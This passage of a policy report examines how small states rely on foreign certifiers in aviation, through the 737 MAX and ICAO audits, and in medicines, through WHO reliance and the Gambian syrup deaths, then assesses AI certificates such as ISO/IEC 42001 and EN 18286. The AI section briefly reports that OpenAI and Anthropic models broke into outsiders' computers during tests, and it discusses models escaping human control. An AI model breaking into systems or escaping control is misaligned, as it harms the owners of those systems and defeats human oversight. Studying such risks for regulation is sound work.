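Until 2025, Brunei approved only aircraft whose designs had certificates from the US, Canadian, European or Brazilian regulators, according to The Star's *In boost to planemaker COMAC, Brunei allows China-made jets* (2025). In October 2025, it revised its rules to give type certificates from the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) the same standing as those from the US, EU and Canadian regulators, The Star's *Brunei adopts China's Airworthiness Code* (2025) reported.

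The Star reports that GallopAir, a start-up airline focused on Brunei and backed by Chinese investors, led the push for the change, seeking permission to operate 30 jets it had ordered from the Chinese state manufacturer COMAC in 2023. Half the order was for the C919, COMAC's larger and newer model, which no airline outside China had ordered before. The Star also describes how Beijing has used its relationships with Cambodia, Laos, Vietnam and Indonesia to place COMAC's smaller C909 with airlines there.

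CleanTechnica treats Brunei's decision as evidence that China's regulator has earned trust comparable to that of its Western counterparts, but the evidence is weak because an airline with Chinese backing and 30 Chinese jets on order needed the decision. The same article calls the decision a practical choice that spares the airline years of waiting for Western regulators to approve the aircraft. It also predicts that most countries outside Europe and the United States will follow, which may be right, and notes that a Vietnamese decree now allows imports of aircraft from China. Brunei's decision shows that a government can choose a certifier for reasons other than the quality of its testing, though it doesn't show that Chinese certification is poor. A government without the staff to compare certifiers will find it hard to demonstrate that it chose one for the quality of its testing.

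Adding China to Brunei's list of accepted authorities gave aircraft another way to qualify without adding a check, because an aircraft needs approval from only one authority on the list. Requiring approval from two independent authorities would protect against a mistake by one of them, but it would exclude aircraft that only one has certified. Brunei's decisions also affect its neighbours. When it issues a certificate of airworthiness for a C909, Article 33 obliges them to recognise it, as long as the requirements for issuing it meet the international minimum.

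### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what happens when a certifier that other states rely on makes a mistake. Boeing developed the MAX from the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, so the FAA approved the new model in 2017 by amending an old type certificate and concentrating on the changes. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which altered its handling. To compensate, Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and Boeing did not explain the software in the pilots' manuals.

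The FAA had not examined all of this itself. US law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf, because it could never employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. For the MAX, it left Boeing to approve the safety assessment that covered MCAS. During development Boeing had given the software more power to move the tail than first planned, and the responsible FAA staff did not fully understand the change. In October 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

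This kind of delegation directly affects importing states. Brunei's import conditions, as the FAA recorded them in 2014, allow people acting for the FAA to certify engines and parts for export, with the FAA assuming full responsibility. An official in Brunei who reads the resulting form can see that it was issued under the FAA's authority, but cannot easily tell how closely the FAA itself checked.

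The EU's regulator, EASA, validated the MAX in 2017 without examining MCAS as a safety-critical system, and many smaller authorities accepted the aircraft because American or European regulators had approved it. Approvals from several governments could therefore make a MAX arriving in a small country look better tested than it was, because they all relied on one company's assessment of MCAS.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive telling airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, and the MAX kept flying. The FAA also estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but this analysis did not become public until December 2019. On 10 March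 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

China's regulator was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, on 11 March, citing similarities between the two crashes. Indonesia followed the same day, and Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the EU acted on 12 March. The FAA said on 11 March that the MAX was still airworthy and grounded it on 13 March, after Canada had done so. A state that automatically followed the FAA, as the regulator in the state of design, would have kept the MAX flying for two days after the first groundings, while much of the world stopped flying it.

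The crashes changed how foreign authorities treated American certificates. CleanTechnica writes that the FAA's type certificate had been a "global passport" before 2019, and that European, Canadian and several Asian regulators then insisted on their own reviews. The FAA cleared a modified MAX to fly in November 2020, but EASA waited until January 2021. EASA had its own pilots fly the aircraft first, and it attached conditions that the FAA had not, including a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Canada also set extra requirements, and China waited until December 2021. EASA announced that it would examine future American designs more independently, and the US Congress tightened the rules on delegation to manufacturers.

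These remedies were available to authorities that employed test pilots and flight-control engineers. A small state could not have found the flaw in MCAS before the crashes or judged the repair afterwards. It could wait to see whether EASA, Canada and China agreed with the FAA, a sensible precaution that takes little effort. But that works only when several capable authorities actually repeat the work, and in 2017 none had done so for MCAS.

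### What the importing state still does

A type certificate does not show whether an airline in Brunei trains its crews properly or skips maintenance when money is short, so the airline's own government has to find out. Small states often hire help for this. Niue's Act, for example, allows its Director of Civil Aviation, with the minister's consent, to contract out specified powers and functions to bodies such as PASO and ICAO. The director may not delegate the power to suspend or revoke an aviation licence or certificate, but the section on contracting does not repeat that limit, so a careful government would write it into the contract.

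States must also apply the safety directives that the state of design writes. Another country can give these directives legal force by citing them, but an official must still work out which aircraft on the national register they affect and check that the airline has done the work. Brunei prepares for this when it certifies the first aircraft of a type, when, according to the FAA, the applicant must arrange a continuing supply of updates to the manuals. Passing on a directive does not always make an aircraft safe. After the Lion Air crash, airlines could comply fully with the FAA's order of November 2018 and still be flying a dangerous aircraft.

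Grounding aircraft requires less technical knowledge than any of this. Under section 28 of Niue's Act, the director may detain every aircraft of a class on reasonable grounds for believing that they may endanger people and that prompt action is necessary. Owners can ask for written reasons and appeal to the High Court. The director does not have to establish what is wrong with the aircraft. China and Singapore had not established this either when they stopped flights of a new model in March 2019, after it had been in two similar crashes within five months. They had the legal power to stop flights and did not wait for the authority that had certified the design.

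## What do ICAO's oversight audits check, and what follows a bad result?

When an airliner registered in Brunei lands in Manila, Philippine inspectors can read its documents and examine its tyres, but they cannot tell whether Brunei's aviation authority inspects the airline at home. Yet the Chicago Convention normally obliges the Philippines to accept Brunei's certificate. For the Convention's first fifty years, nobody checked systematically whether governments met its minimum standards. ICAO now checks this through oversight audits, which examine how well a state supervises its aviation industry rather than the industry's products. Proposals to audit how states supervise AI use these audits as a model.

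### How governments came to accept audits

In January 1990 a Colombian Boeing 707 ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The United States had no routine way to assess the foreign authorities that supervised airlines flying to its airports, so the FAA began assessing them in 1992, and many failed.

ICAO first responded in the mid-1990s by offering confidential assessments to states that asked for one. In 1998 its Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, made regular audits compulsory. The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) began the following year, according to SKYbrary's *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* (2024). ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, attributes the programme to a rise in accidents during the late 1980s and 1990s. The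 American assessments probably contributed to its creation too, since governments that disliked being graded by the United States could more easily accept an audit by an organisation they belonged to.

By January 2025 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 member states, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic. The other six were three small island states (Dominica, Kiribati and Tuvalu) and three states that have had recent civil wars (Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen).

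### Eight elements and 790 questions

ICAO divides a state's supervision into eight "critical elements". The table gives the average score for each across the 159 states in ICAO's ten-year comparison.

| Critical element | What the state must have or do | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
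| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match the international standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system | An authority with enough staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified personnel | Minimum qualifications and continuing training for technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks on people and companies before they start work | 69.4% | 74.0% |
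| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspection of those who hold licences and certificates | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Making sure that somebody fixes the problems inspectors find, using penalties if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

ICAO calls the first five "establishment" elements (what a state sets up) and the last three "implementation" elements (what it then does). Over the ten years, establishment scores rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points and implementation scores by an average of 3.7.

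A state can copy much of what the establishment elements require, including laws, regulations and manuals. ICAO reports better results on legislation among states that adopted or adapted regulations from elsewhere. But 35% of those states had no comprehensive process for keeping the borrowed rules up to date when ICAO amended its standards.

The auditors work through a list of protocol questions, each tied to one critical element and one area of aviation, such as airworthiness or accident investigation. The edition in use from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. An auditor marks each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory, or sets the question aside if it does not apply, such as a question about aircraft design in a country that designs no aircraft. The state must supply the evidence, and if it supplies too little, the auditor records a finding against it.

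The effective implementation score is the percentage of applicable questions that a state answers satisfactorily. Suppose that 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a state and that it answers 434 of the other 700 satisfactorily. Its score is 434 ÷ 700, or 62%. If a consultant then rewrites the state's regulations and manuals, and this makes 70 more answers satisfactory, the score rises to 504 ÷ 700, or 72%, even though the state's inspectors have not visited any more aircraft. The formula gives every question the same weight. ICAO calculates a separate score for "priority" questions, those with the greatest bearing on operational safety, but governments announce the overall score.

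### The spread between regions

ICAO reported in July 2026 that the global average reached 69% in 2025. Its *EUR 2025 Annual Safety Report* (2025) gives an average of 77.5% for ICAO's European region, whose 55 states include Algeria and Russia. The region's figure for the priority questions was only 64.8%. Africa averaged 62.2%, according to the African Civil Aviation Commission's presentation *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026).

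The gap in enforcement is much wider than the gap in these averages. In 2024, West and Central African states scored 82.6% on legislation, close to the 84.5% for Europe and the North Atlantic. On resolving safety issues, they scored 35.7%, against 70.5%. They have therefore largely caught up on legislation, which a state can copy from others, but remain far behind on enforcement, which requires inspectors and the authority to make airlines obey them.

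Single scores are harder to interpret. New Zealand, whose rules Solomon Islands has adopted, scored 70.05% in its 2025 audit. This was lower than its previous score, although the auditors found no significant safety issues (Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand, 2026). FBC News reported that Fiji scored 76.25%. The six-point difference is not enough to conclude that Fiji supervises its airlines better than New Zealand does.

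### What a state must do after a bad audit

For each finding, the state sends ICAO a corrective action plan, which must name who will do what and by when. ICAO closes the finding only after it has verified the evidence. It can verify new laws and procedures from its headquarters, but it has to send a team to answer most questions about how the state applies them.

By 2025, European states had submitted 82.7% of the plans they owed but had reported completing only 27.6%. Worldwide, ICAO's auditors recorded 2,862 findings that year and closed 985, according to the programme's newsletter, *USOAP Insight* (2026). ICAO completed only 20 audits and other checks in 2025, so a published score can be many years old. The programme's new head wants to explore time limits on old results.

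The most serious result is a significant safety concern. ICAO raises one when a state lets the holder of an approval, such as an airline, keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO sends the technical details to every member state so that each can decide how to protect itself. ICAO stresses that a concern does not show that any particular airline is unsafe, because it audits governments, not airlines. The African Civil Aviation Commission counted 15 such concerns in Africa in 2012 and three in 2025.

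Publishing audit results also puts some pressure on states. AeroSafety World (2008) reported that by mid-2008 every member state had agreed to let ICAO post its results online, although a state could limit the release to a one-page chart. Today anyone can look up a state's scores on ICAO's website.

### Who can close a market

ICAO cannot fine a government or ban an airline. The main enforcers of its standards are the United States and the European Union, which can restrict access to their own airports.

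The FAA still runs its own assessments and puts each country into one of two categories. Airlines from a Category 1 country may apply to start or expand flights to the United States. If the FAA moves a country to Category 2, that country's airlines may keep their existing U.S. flights, under closer inspection, but cannot add any. U.S. airlines must also stop using their own flight numbers to sell seats on those airlines' flights. The FAA assesses only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or have a U.S. airline selling seats on their flights in this way.

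The EU has published its air safety list since 2006. The European Commission, advised by experts from the member states, can ban a single airline or every airline that a given state certifies. Its evidence includes ICAO's audits and the results of inspections of foreign aircraft at European airports. In June 2025 the list covered 169 airlines, and the Commission had banned 142 of them because it considered their governments' supervision inadequate. A well-run airline can therefore be shut out of the European market because its regulator is inadequate, which gives it a reason to press for reform at home.

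The Philippines faced both sanctions. The FAA moved it to Category 2 in January 2008. That March, a new law replaced the old aviation office with the Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines, which had its own revenue. ICAO's auditors nevertheless raised significant safety concerns in 2009, and at the end of March 2010 the EU banned every Philippine airline. Philippine Airlines had bought long-range Boeing 777s, but the FAA downgrade kept it from using them on its American routes.

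ICAO withdrew its concerns in early 2013, after a team visited to check the corrections. The EU cleared Philippine Airlines that July, and the airline began flying to London in November. In April 2014 the FAA restored Category 1 and the EU cleared a second airline, Cebu Pacific. The EU lifted the ban on all other Philippine airlines in June 2015. The new authority existed in law within two months of the downgrade, but it took about six years to satisfy the FAA and more than seven to satisfy the EU completely.

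The Philippines had more than 90 million people and a large airline that was losing business. The sanctions put much less pressure on a government whose airlines fly only at home or to neighbouring countries. They also depend on the United States and the European Union continuing to pay for assessments of other governments, which neither has promised ICAO it will do.

### Sharing inspectors

ICAO's main remedy for states too small to staff an authority is a regional safety oversight organisation, through which several governments share experts. Six Eastern Caribbean countries have a single authority that certifies and inspects for all of them. Most other regional bodies lend specialists to national authorities, which keep the power to decide.

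The Pacific Aviation Safety Office, which has ten members, is a body of this kind. The $13 million plan to strengthen it would cost less than $3 million a year if the money lasts five years. That is cheap compared with running ten complete national authorities, but there is little evidence yet of what the money will achieve. ICAO carried out a pilot assessment of the office before the pandemic, and another was proposed for 2027 at the office's annual meeting in May 2026.

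Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in an audit in August and September 2023 to 91.45% after an ICAO team returned in April 2026 to check the corrections, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Okeke-Korieocha, writing in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, reports that the Banjul Accord Group's regional body, which serves seven West African states, supplied experts before and during a later ICAO mission. But Nigeria is by far the largest of the seven and has a substantial aviation authority of its own, so its improvement is weak evidence of what the same body could do for The Gambia.

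States that share an aviation authority also share the consequences when it fails. The FAA gives the six Eastern Caribbean states a single rating, and in 2020 it downgraded all six to Category 2. ICAO has begun assessing regional bodies as well, partly to help governments judge whether these bodies deserve their trust, but it assesses only those that volunteer and pay. The East African Community's agency was the first to complete the current form of assessment, in October 2024.

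ICAO states that "ultimate responsibility for safety oversight remains with the States themselves", whichever tasks they delegate to a regional body. A government that delegates still needs enough people to deal with that body and act on its reports.

### Do higher scores mean fewer deaths?

The best direct evidence comes from two versions of one study. Spence (2013), in a master's thesis titled *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, compared states' compliance with ICAO standards with the fatality rates of their commercial aviation. Fatality rates fell as compliance rose, and the relationship was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its industry. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), under the same title, used negative binomial regression, which suits counts of rare events that vary widely from one state to the next. They again found a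 link between compliance and fatalities, but fatality rates were also associated with GDP and population.

It is hard to tell from those associations what the audits themselves contribute. Richer countries tend to have newer aircraft and better-equipped airports as well as more inspectors. *Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026) found that states with more effective governments, as measured by the World Bank's governance indicators, also had higher audit scores. A good score may therefore partly reflect a competent state, which would have had fewer crashes even if ICAO had never audited it. In *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011), ICAO wrote that scores "correlate with accident rates", as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation. Elsewhere in the report, ICAO called effective implementation "instrumental" to good safety outcomes, which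 a correlation cannot establish.

Comparing audit scores with accident rates by region gives noisy results. Africa has a below-average audit score and the highest accident rate of any region, at 7.86 per million flights in 2025, according to airline industry figures in Cyprus Mail's *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel* (2026). But AFCAC puts Africa's rate at 3.39 per million departures, less than half as high. ICAO's European region has an above-average audit score, but it had 2.70 accidents per million departures in 2025, more than the global rate of 2.2. Nearly half of Europe's 25 accidents involved turbulence or ground handling, and only one was fatal, or about 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures, the same as the global rate. There were only four fatal accidents worldwide that year, so one more would have changed the comparison.

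ICAO also points out that fatal accidents since 1999 have stayed well below the number it would expect if the best accident rate of the previous 25 years had continued as traffic grew. But ICAO acknowledges that aircraft technology improved over the same period, and the programme covers almost every state, so there is no group of unaudited countries for comparison.

Re-audits provide better evidence that the programme changes what governments do. When ICAO audited states again between 2014 and 2024, scores rose in 50 cases, by 20.8 points on average, and fell in 39, by 15.3 points. ICAO takes the overall average gain of about five points as a sign that audits work. But so many large falls mean that either supervision often deteriorates between audits, or scores depend a good deal on the auditors and the questions they ask.

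The most common criticism is that the audits measure paperwork. The ten-year figures support this, because scores rose fastest for what a state can show in documents and slowest for resolving safety problems. High marks are also weak evidence that any single technical judgement was sound. An auditor can confirm that an authority has a procedure for certifying flight-control software without learning that its engineers misunderstood MCAS. But three of the eight elements concern what inspectors do, and states score worst on two of them, so the audits can detect weak enforcement.

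ICAO has accepted part of the criticism. It has trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish the "formal existence of processes" from their use in practice, starting with audit questions about how companies manage safety. A study group is due to meet between September 2026 and May 2027 to consider how far the audits could focus on outcomes and give small states more practical support.

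## What have medicines regulators learned from relying on foreign authorities?

Like its aviation authority, a small country's medicines regulator supervises mostly imported products. It cannot repeat the clinical trials or inspect every foreign factory, so it uses what larger regulators have found. But an airline receives only a few aircraft, each with its own papers, while pharmacies receive new batches of medicine all the time, and one batch can be poisonous even if the last was safe. The World Health Organization (WHO) has written more explicit guidance on relying on other regulators than most fields have, and it runs a procedure that applies this guidance.

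### Few regulators could manage alone

WHO rates national regulators from level 1 to level 4. Level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system, and level 4 means an advanced one that keeps improving. In April 2022, 56 countries had regulators at level 3 or 4, and the other 138 were below level 3. In August 2026 Mozambique became the tenth African country to reach level 3, according to a WHO announcement carried in WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*.

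Outside assessment of medicines regulators is less complete than in aviation, where ICAO has audited nearly every state. WHO (2025) reported that 45 regulators in its African Region had assessed themselves by 2025, but that WHO had formally assessed only 15. WHO also coaches many of the authorities it later rates, as it did in Mozambique, which could compromise its independence. A new panel of independent experts partly addresses this concern by advising on whether WHO's findings support its ratings.

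WHO keeps a more demanding list of regulators that others might rely on. By the end of 2025 it had designated 41 WHO Listed Authorities in 38 countries, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). This designation replaces an older category of "stringent" authorities, which WHO had defined mainly by their ties to a council founded by American, European and Japanese regulators and drug companies. Listing depends on how an authority performs, so Indonesia could join in 2025 alongside Japan and Canada.

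### What WHO expects of a regulator that relies

WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) treats recognition as a more formal kind of reliance that usually needs a specific legal basis. WHO says that a regulator relying on a foreign assessment still makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. The effort saved should go into work that no foreign authority can do, such as monitoring side effects, sampling medicines on sale, and supervising local manufacturers and distributors.

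WHO describes four ways of relying on others to approve a medicine, in increasing order of effort.

| Approach | What the relying regulator does |
|---|---|
| Checking sameness | Confirms that the product is the one the foreign authority assessed |
| Checking local fit | Also asks whether the foreign conclusions hold for its own patients, diseases and climate |
| Abridged assessment | Reviews some of the data itself, with the foreign report as a guide |
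| Joint assessment | Shares the review with other regulators |

The first check is compulsory in all four. Two products are the same only if they match in every essential respect, including ingredients, strength, manufacturing process and the suppliers of the active ingredient, so a tablet with the same name from a different factory may need a new review. The second check matters because a medicine that keeps for three years in Switzerland may spoil much sooner in Zambia.

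WHO also tells regulators to publish a list of the foreign authorities they rely on, with the criteria for choosing them. *Reference National Regulatory Authorities for Medicines, Vaccines and New Molecule Entities*, from Sri Lanka's medicines regulator, the NMRA, lists Australia, Canada, Japan and many European countries, including Liechtenstein, which has about 40,000 people. Liechtenstein is probably on the list because WHO's old definition of a stringent authority named it, based on a mutual recognition agreement, and not because the NMRA had studied its work.

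Very small authorities on such lists may be relying on a neighbour. WHO recommends going back to the original assessment, but accepts that a regulator may sometimes rely on a decision that was itself based on another regulator's. Such chains carry the same danger as the Boeing 737 MAX approvals, when several governments relied on one company's analysis. WHO also takes no responsibility for how others use its own lists. In its July 2026 list of reference authorities for medical devices, WHO (2026) leaves the final decision and the responsibility with whoever relies on the list.

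### How collaborative registration works

WHO's collaborative registration procedure, which began in 2013, puts these principles to work in five steps:

1. A manufacturer submits its full data to WHO's prequalification programme, which vets products for international buyers, or to a regulator that WHO accepts as a reference. Experts there assess the data and check that the factories meet manufacturing standards.
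2. The manufacturer applies to the importing country, confirms that the product is the same, and consents to the sharing of the reports.
3. The national regulator receives the assessment and inspection reports in confidence. Under the prequalification route these are unredacted, so its staff can see the doubts and reservations behind the approval as well as the result.
4. The regulator checks sameness, the local label, and anything about the country's climate or patients that might change the balance of benefit and risk.
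5. It approves or refuses the product within 90 calendar days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer.

The regulator also needs to hear about changes made after approval, such as a new ingredient supplier. Otherwise, the product on sale can gradually come to differ from the one described in the reports without the regulator knowing.

The procedure is fast. WHO reports that in November 2025 Zambia approved lenacapavir, a new medicine for preventing HIV, after 12 working days of review, and Zimbabwe then approved it after 18. The first vaccine to go through a relaunched version of the procedure took 23 working days. Diagnostic tests took longer, averaging 71 days for 38 products according to WHO, but that average was within the limit. For changes to medicines already on the market, pilot projects using reliance obtained most approvals within six months, while the usual process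 takes several years.

Lenacapavir is a favorable example because donors and governments badly wanted it. These figures also measure speed, which a regulator could increase by approving every application without checking it. The number of applications that national regulators refused, or of errors they caught in step 4, would be better evidence that the procedure protects patients, but WHO's annual report highlights approvals.

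A larger limitation is that the procedure covers few medicines. By the end of 2025, 69 national regulators and the Caribbean Community had joined the main scheme, and all versions of the procedure had produced 1,712 registrations. That is roughly 25 per national regulator over twelve years, far fewer than the number of medicines in an ordinary pharmacy. Prequalification concentrates on products that international donors buy, such as vaccines and medicines for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. In the version based on stringent authorities' approvals, manufacturers decide whether to allow information to be shared (WHO, 2018), so a company with little interest in a small market can choose not to take part. The procedure also depends on funding for a central team of experts. WHO's department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025, amid deep cuts in international aid.

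Southern African countries assess medicines together without needing a larger regulator to go first. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia founded ZaZiBoNa, named after the four countries, for this purpose in 2013, and it has since become the collaborative procedure of the Southern African Development Community. In a joint assessment, one authority can write the first review, and the others examine it and agree on a single set of questions for the manufacturer. The group issues a recommendation, and each country makes its own decision. By the end of 2025 it had recommended 211 products, 12 of them that year. Joint assessment is slower than collaborative registration, but officials who take part learn to assess medicines, which they would not learn by reading another authority's conclusions.

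### The syrups that reached The Gambia

None of these safeguards protected Gambian children from four syrups made by Maiden Pharmaceuticals, a company in the Indian state of Haryana. In late July 2022, a kidney specialist at the main hospital of The Gambia, a West African country of about 2.5 million people, warned the health ministry that young children were arriving with failing kidneys. About ten weeks later, on 5 October, WHO announced that laboratories had found diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol in the syrups. About 70 children died, most of them under five.

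Both chemicals are toxic and have industrial uses such as antifreeze. They can enter a syrup when its maker uses a contaminated or mislabelled batch of a legitimate ingredient, propylene glycol or glycerine. The danger has been known since at least 1937, when a medicine containing diethylene glycol killed more than 100 Americans. An ordinary medicines laboratory can detect diethylene glycol.

India had several formal controls. Haryana's drug regulator had licensed Maiden to make the four syrups, for export only. Maiden also advertised its factory as "WHO-GMP" (good manufacturing practice) certified. Indian authorities, not WHO, issue these certificates to attest that a factory follows WHO's manufacturing rules. WHO had not approved the syrups.

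A third kind of certificate comes from a 1969 WHO scheme in which the exporting country's regulator certifies the status of a particular product. Some importing countries accept it in place of a full or partial review. A government joins as a certifying member by declaring to WHO that it has effective licensing, competent inspectors and access to an independent laboratory. Even a truthful certificate would not have revealed the poison, because it describes a product and how its maker is regulated, not the contents of a particular batch.

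Only a test of the ingredients or the finished syrup could have done that. After the deaths, inspectors from Haryana reported that Maiden had not tested its propylene glycol for the two chemicals, and the state halted production at the factory. At the time, India did not require syrups to be tested in a government laboratory before export.

Nobody tested the syrups on arrival either. The Gambia had no laboratory that could test them, and its Medicines Control Agency concentrated its limited checks on malaria medicines, antibiotics and painkillers. The government later found that the agency had not registered the syrups, and dismissed two of the agency's senior officials. India's health ministry said importing countries usually test such products before releasing them for use. Each country could therefore assume the other was checking. Aviation law avoids this problem by assigning each task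 to a named state.

The regulator could have found warning signs about Maiden without a laboratory. Authorities in the Indian state of Kerala had already found some of the company's medicines substandard, and Vietnam had once blacklisted it. An official who searched for these findings online and had a rule about whom to trust might have stopped the shipment, or at least sent a sample abroad. The recall also needed people more than equipment, and volunteers went from house to house collecting bottles. Importers had brought in about 50,000 bottles, and several thousand were still missing in October.

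In December 2022 India's drugs controller disputed WHO's findings, saying that samples the company had kept from the same batches contained neither chemical. WHO stood by its test results. A joint investigation by Gambian and American health officials found that contaminated imported medicines were the likely cause of the kidney injuries. A government that depends wholly on the exporter's evidence cannot contest the exporter's report that its samples are clean. The Gambia was fortunate that foreign laboratories had tested bottles collected in the country.

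### Testing what is actually shipped

From June 2023, India required exporters of cough syrup to obtain a certificate of analysis from a government-approved laboratory before shipping. By late that year, about 6% of some 2,100 test reports had found a sample below standard, though not always because of the two poisons. The Gambia went further in July 2023, requiring an independent company in India to inspect and test consignments of Indian medicines before they left. The Gambia had no laboratory, but it could now buy tests of the goods it was going to receive, though it depends on that company's honesty.

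India's new rule covered exported medicines but not those sold in India. In 2025 more than 20 children there died after taking a domestically sold cough syrup contaminated with diethylene glycol. In Indonesia, more than 200 children died in 2022 in an outbreak of kidney injury linked to syrups made in the country. Three years later WHO listed Indonesia's regulator as one that others can rely on. Its supervision may well have improved a great deal, but importers can't use a rating of a regulator's whole system to determine what is in a particular bottle.

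Zambia's regulator had reports on the same lenacapavir product it was approving, while The Gambia's had at most general assurances about a manufacturer when the syrups were imported. The cases also differed in many other ways, including how closely international organisations were watching, so the comparison is limited. But they suggest that reliance works when the certificate covers the product delivered and somebody can check that product and recall it.

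AI makes each of these conditions harder to meet. A developer can change a model overnight, so a certificate for last month's version may not cover the one in use. A company that hosts its model can withdraw it from every customer at once, which is easier than collecting medicine from people's homes. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, no government can recall the copies.

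## Is there an AI certificate worth adopting?

To repeat Zambia's success with medicines, a government would look for a certificate that covers the exact AI model on sale, from a body that has tested whether the model stays under human control. None of the main international, European or American schemes available in December 2026 provides one. Some examine only how a company manages its work, and those that deal with loss of control largely let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. The schemes do produce documents that a low-capacity state could not produce itself.

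### A certificate for the company

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is the easiest to adopt. According to ISO, the standard sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system and suits any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. A bank with a chatbot can therefore hold the same certificate as the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). EVS, Estonia's standards body, says the standard includes leadership commitments, risk assessment, monitoring, audits and corrective action.

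Private bodies, not ISO, carry out the audits and issue the certificates, as Bologa explains for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), sets out what those bodies must be able to do. In January 2026 UKAS accredited the British Standards Institution as the first certifier under its scheme. Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic now hold certificates. Those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft cover only parts of their AI operations, so an official needs to check a certificate's scope before accepting it.

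OpenAI and Anthropic are both certified, and both had models break into outsiders' computers during tests. This is not a contradiction, because an auditor checks whether the company has a working process for noticing and correcting problems. A company might lose its certificate for ignoring a break-in, but a model's ability to escape does not by itself count against the company.

Any state can cite ISO/IEC 42001 today. Estonia has a national edition, and Slovenia's SIST published one as *Information technology* (2025). A ministry could require the foreign owner of a large data centre to hold a certificate, so that someone there is at least responsible for handling AI incidents. Requiring one from every local firm that uses AI would be a mistake, because small companies may struggle to pay the consultants and auditors.

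### Europe's first harmonised standard

The EU links its AI standards to specific legal duties, but only one of the standards is ready. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025, a deadline they missed. Slides from the Council of the EU give August 2026 as the new deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of October 2026, describes all but one of the standards as still under development. A factsheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from the responsible committee and 35 in preparation, but the 18 include texts such as a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

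The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews a standard's substance before giving it legal effect by citing it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026. Providers that follow the standard are now presumed to meet the AI Act's requirements on quality management.

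EN 18286 changes little for a foreign ministry, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard concerns how a company organises and documents its work. It applies to high-risk systems, which the EU AI Act defines mainly by their use, for example in hiring, critical infrastructure or law enforcement. An AI agent that a customer runs in a rented data centre to write code would normally fall outside that group, even if it were capable of breaking into a hospital's computer network.

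The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Even then, providers will assess their own systems for most uses on the Act's list, so there will often be no outside certificate for a foreign state to accept. A state could write EN 18286 into its law now, but it would do better to wait for the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, which should cover more of how a system behaves.

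Article 39 of the Act allows testing bodies outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies, which EU governments designate to assess high-risk systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 39*, the EU must first have an agreement with the testing body's country, and the testing body must meet the requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* connects the rule with the EU's commitments under the TBT Agreement.

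Article 39 allows foreign laboratories to test products for the European market. It does not commit the EU to testing products for other markets, and a low-capacity state has no laboratory to put forward. Such a state also does not need Article 39 to accept European certificates, because it can recognise them unilaterally once notified bodies issue them.

### A code without a certificate

The EU has rules for general-purpose AI models but no standard. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against providers of these models, and providers of the most advanced ones must address risks that include loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which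 the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Each provider that signs the chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework that explains how it will measure risks and which it will accept.

The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but the European Parliament points out that only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2025) warned in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

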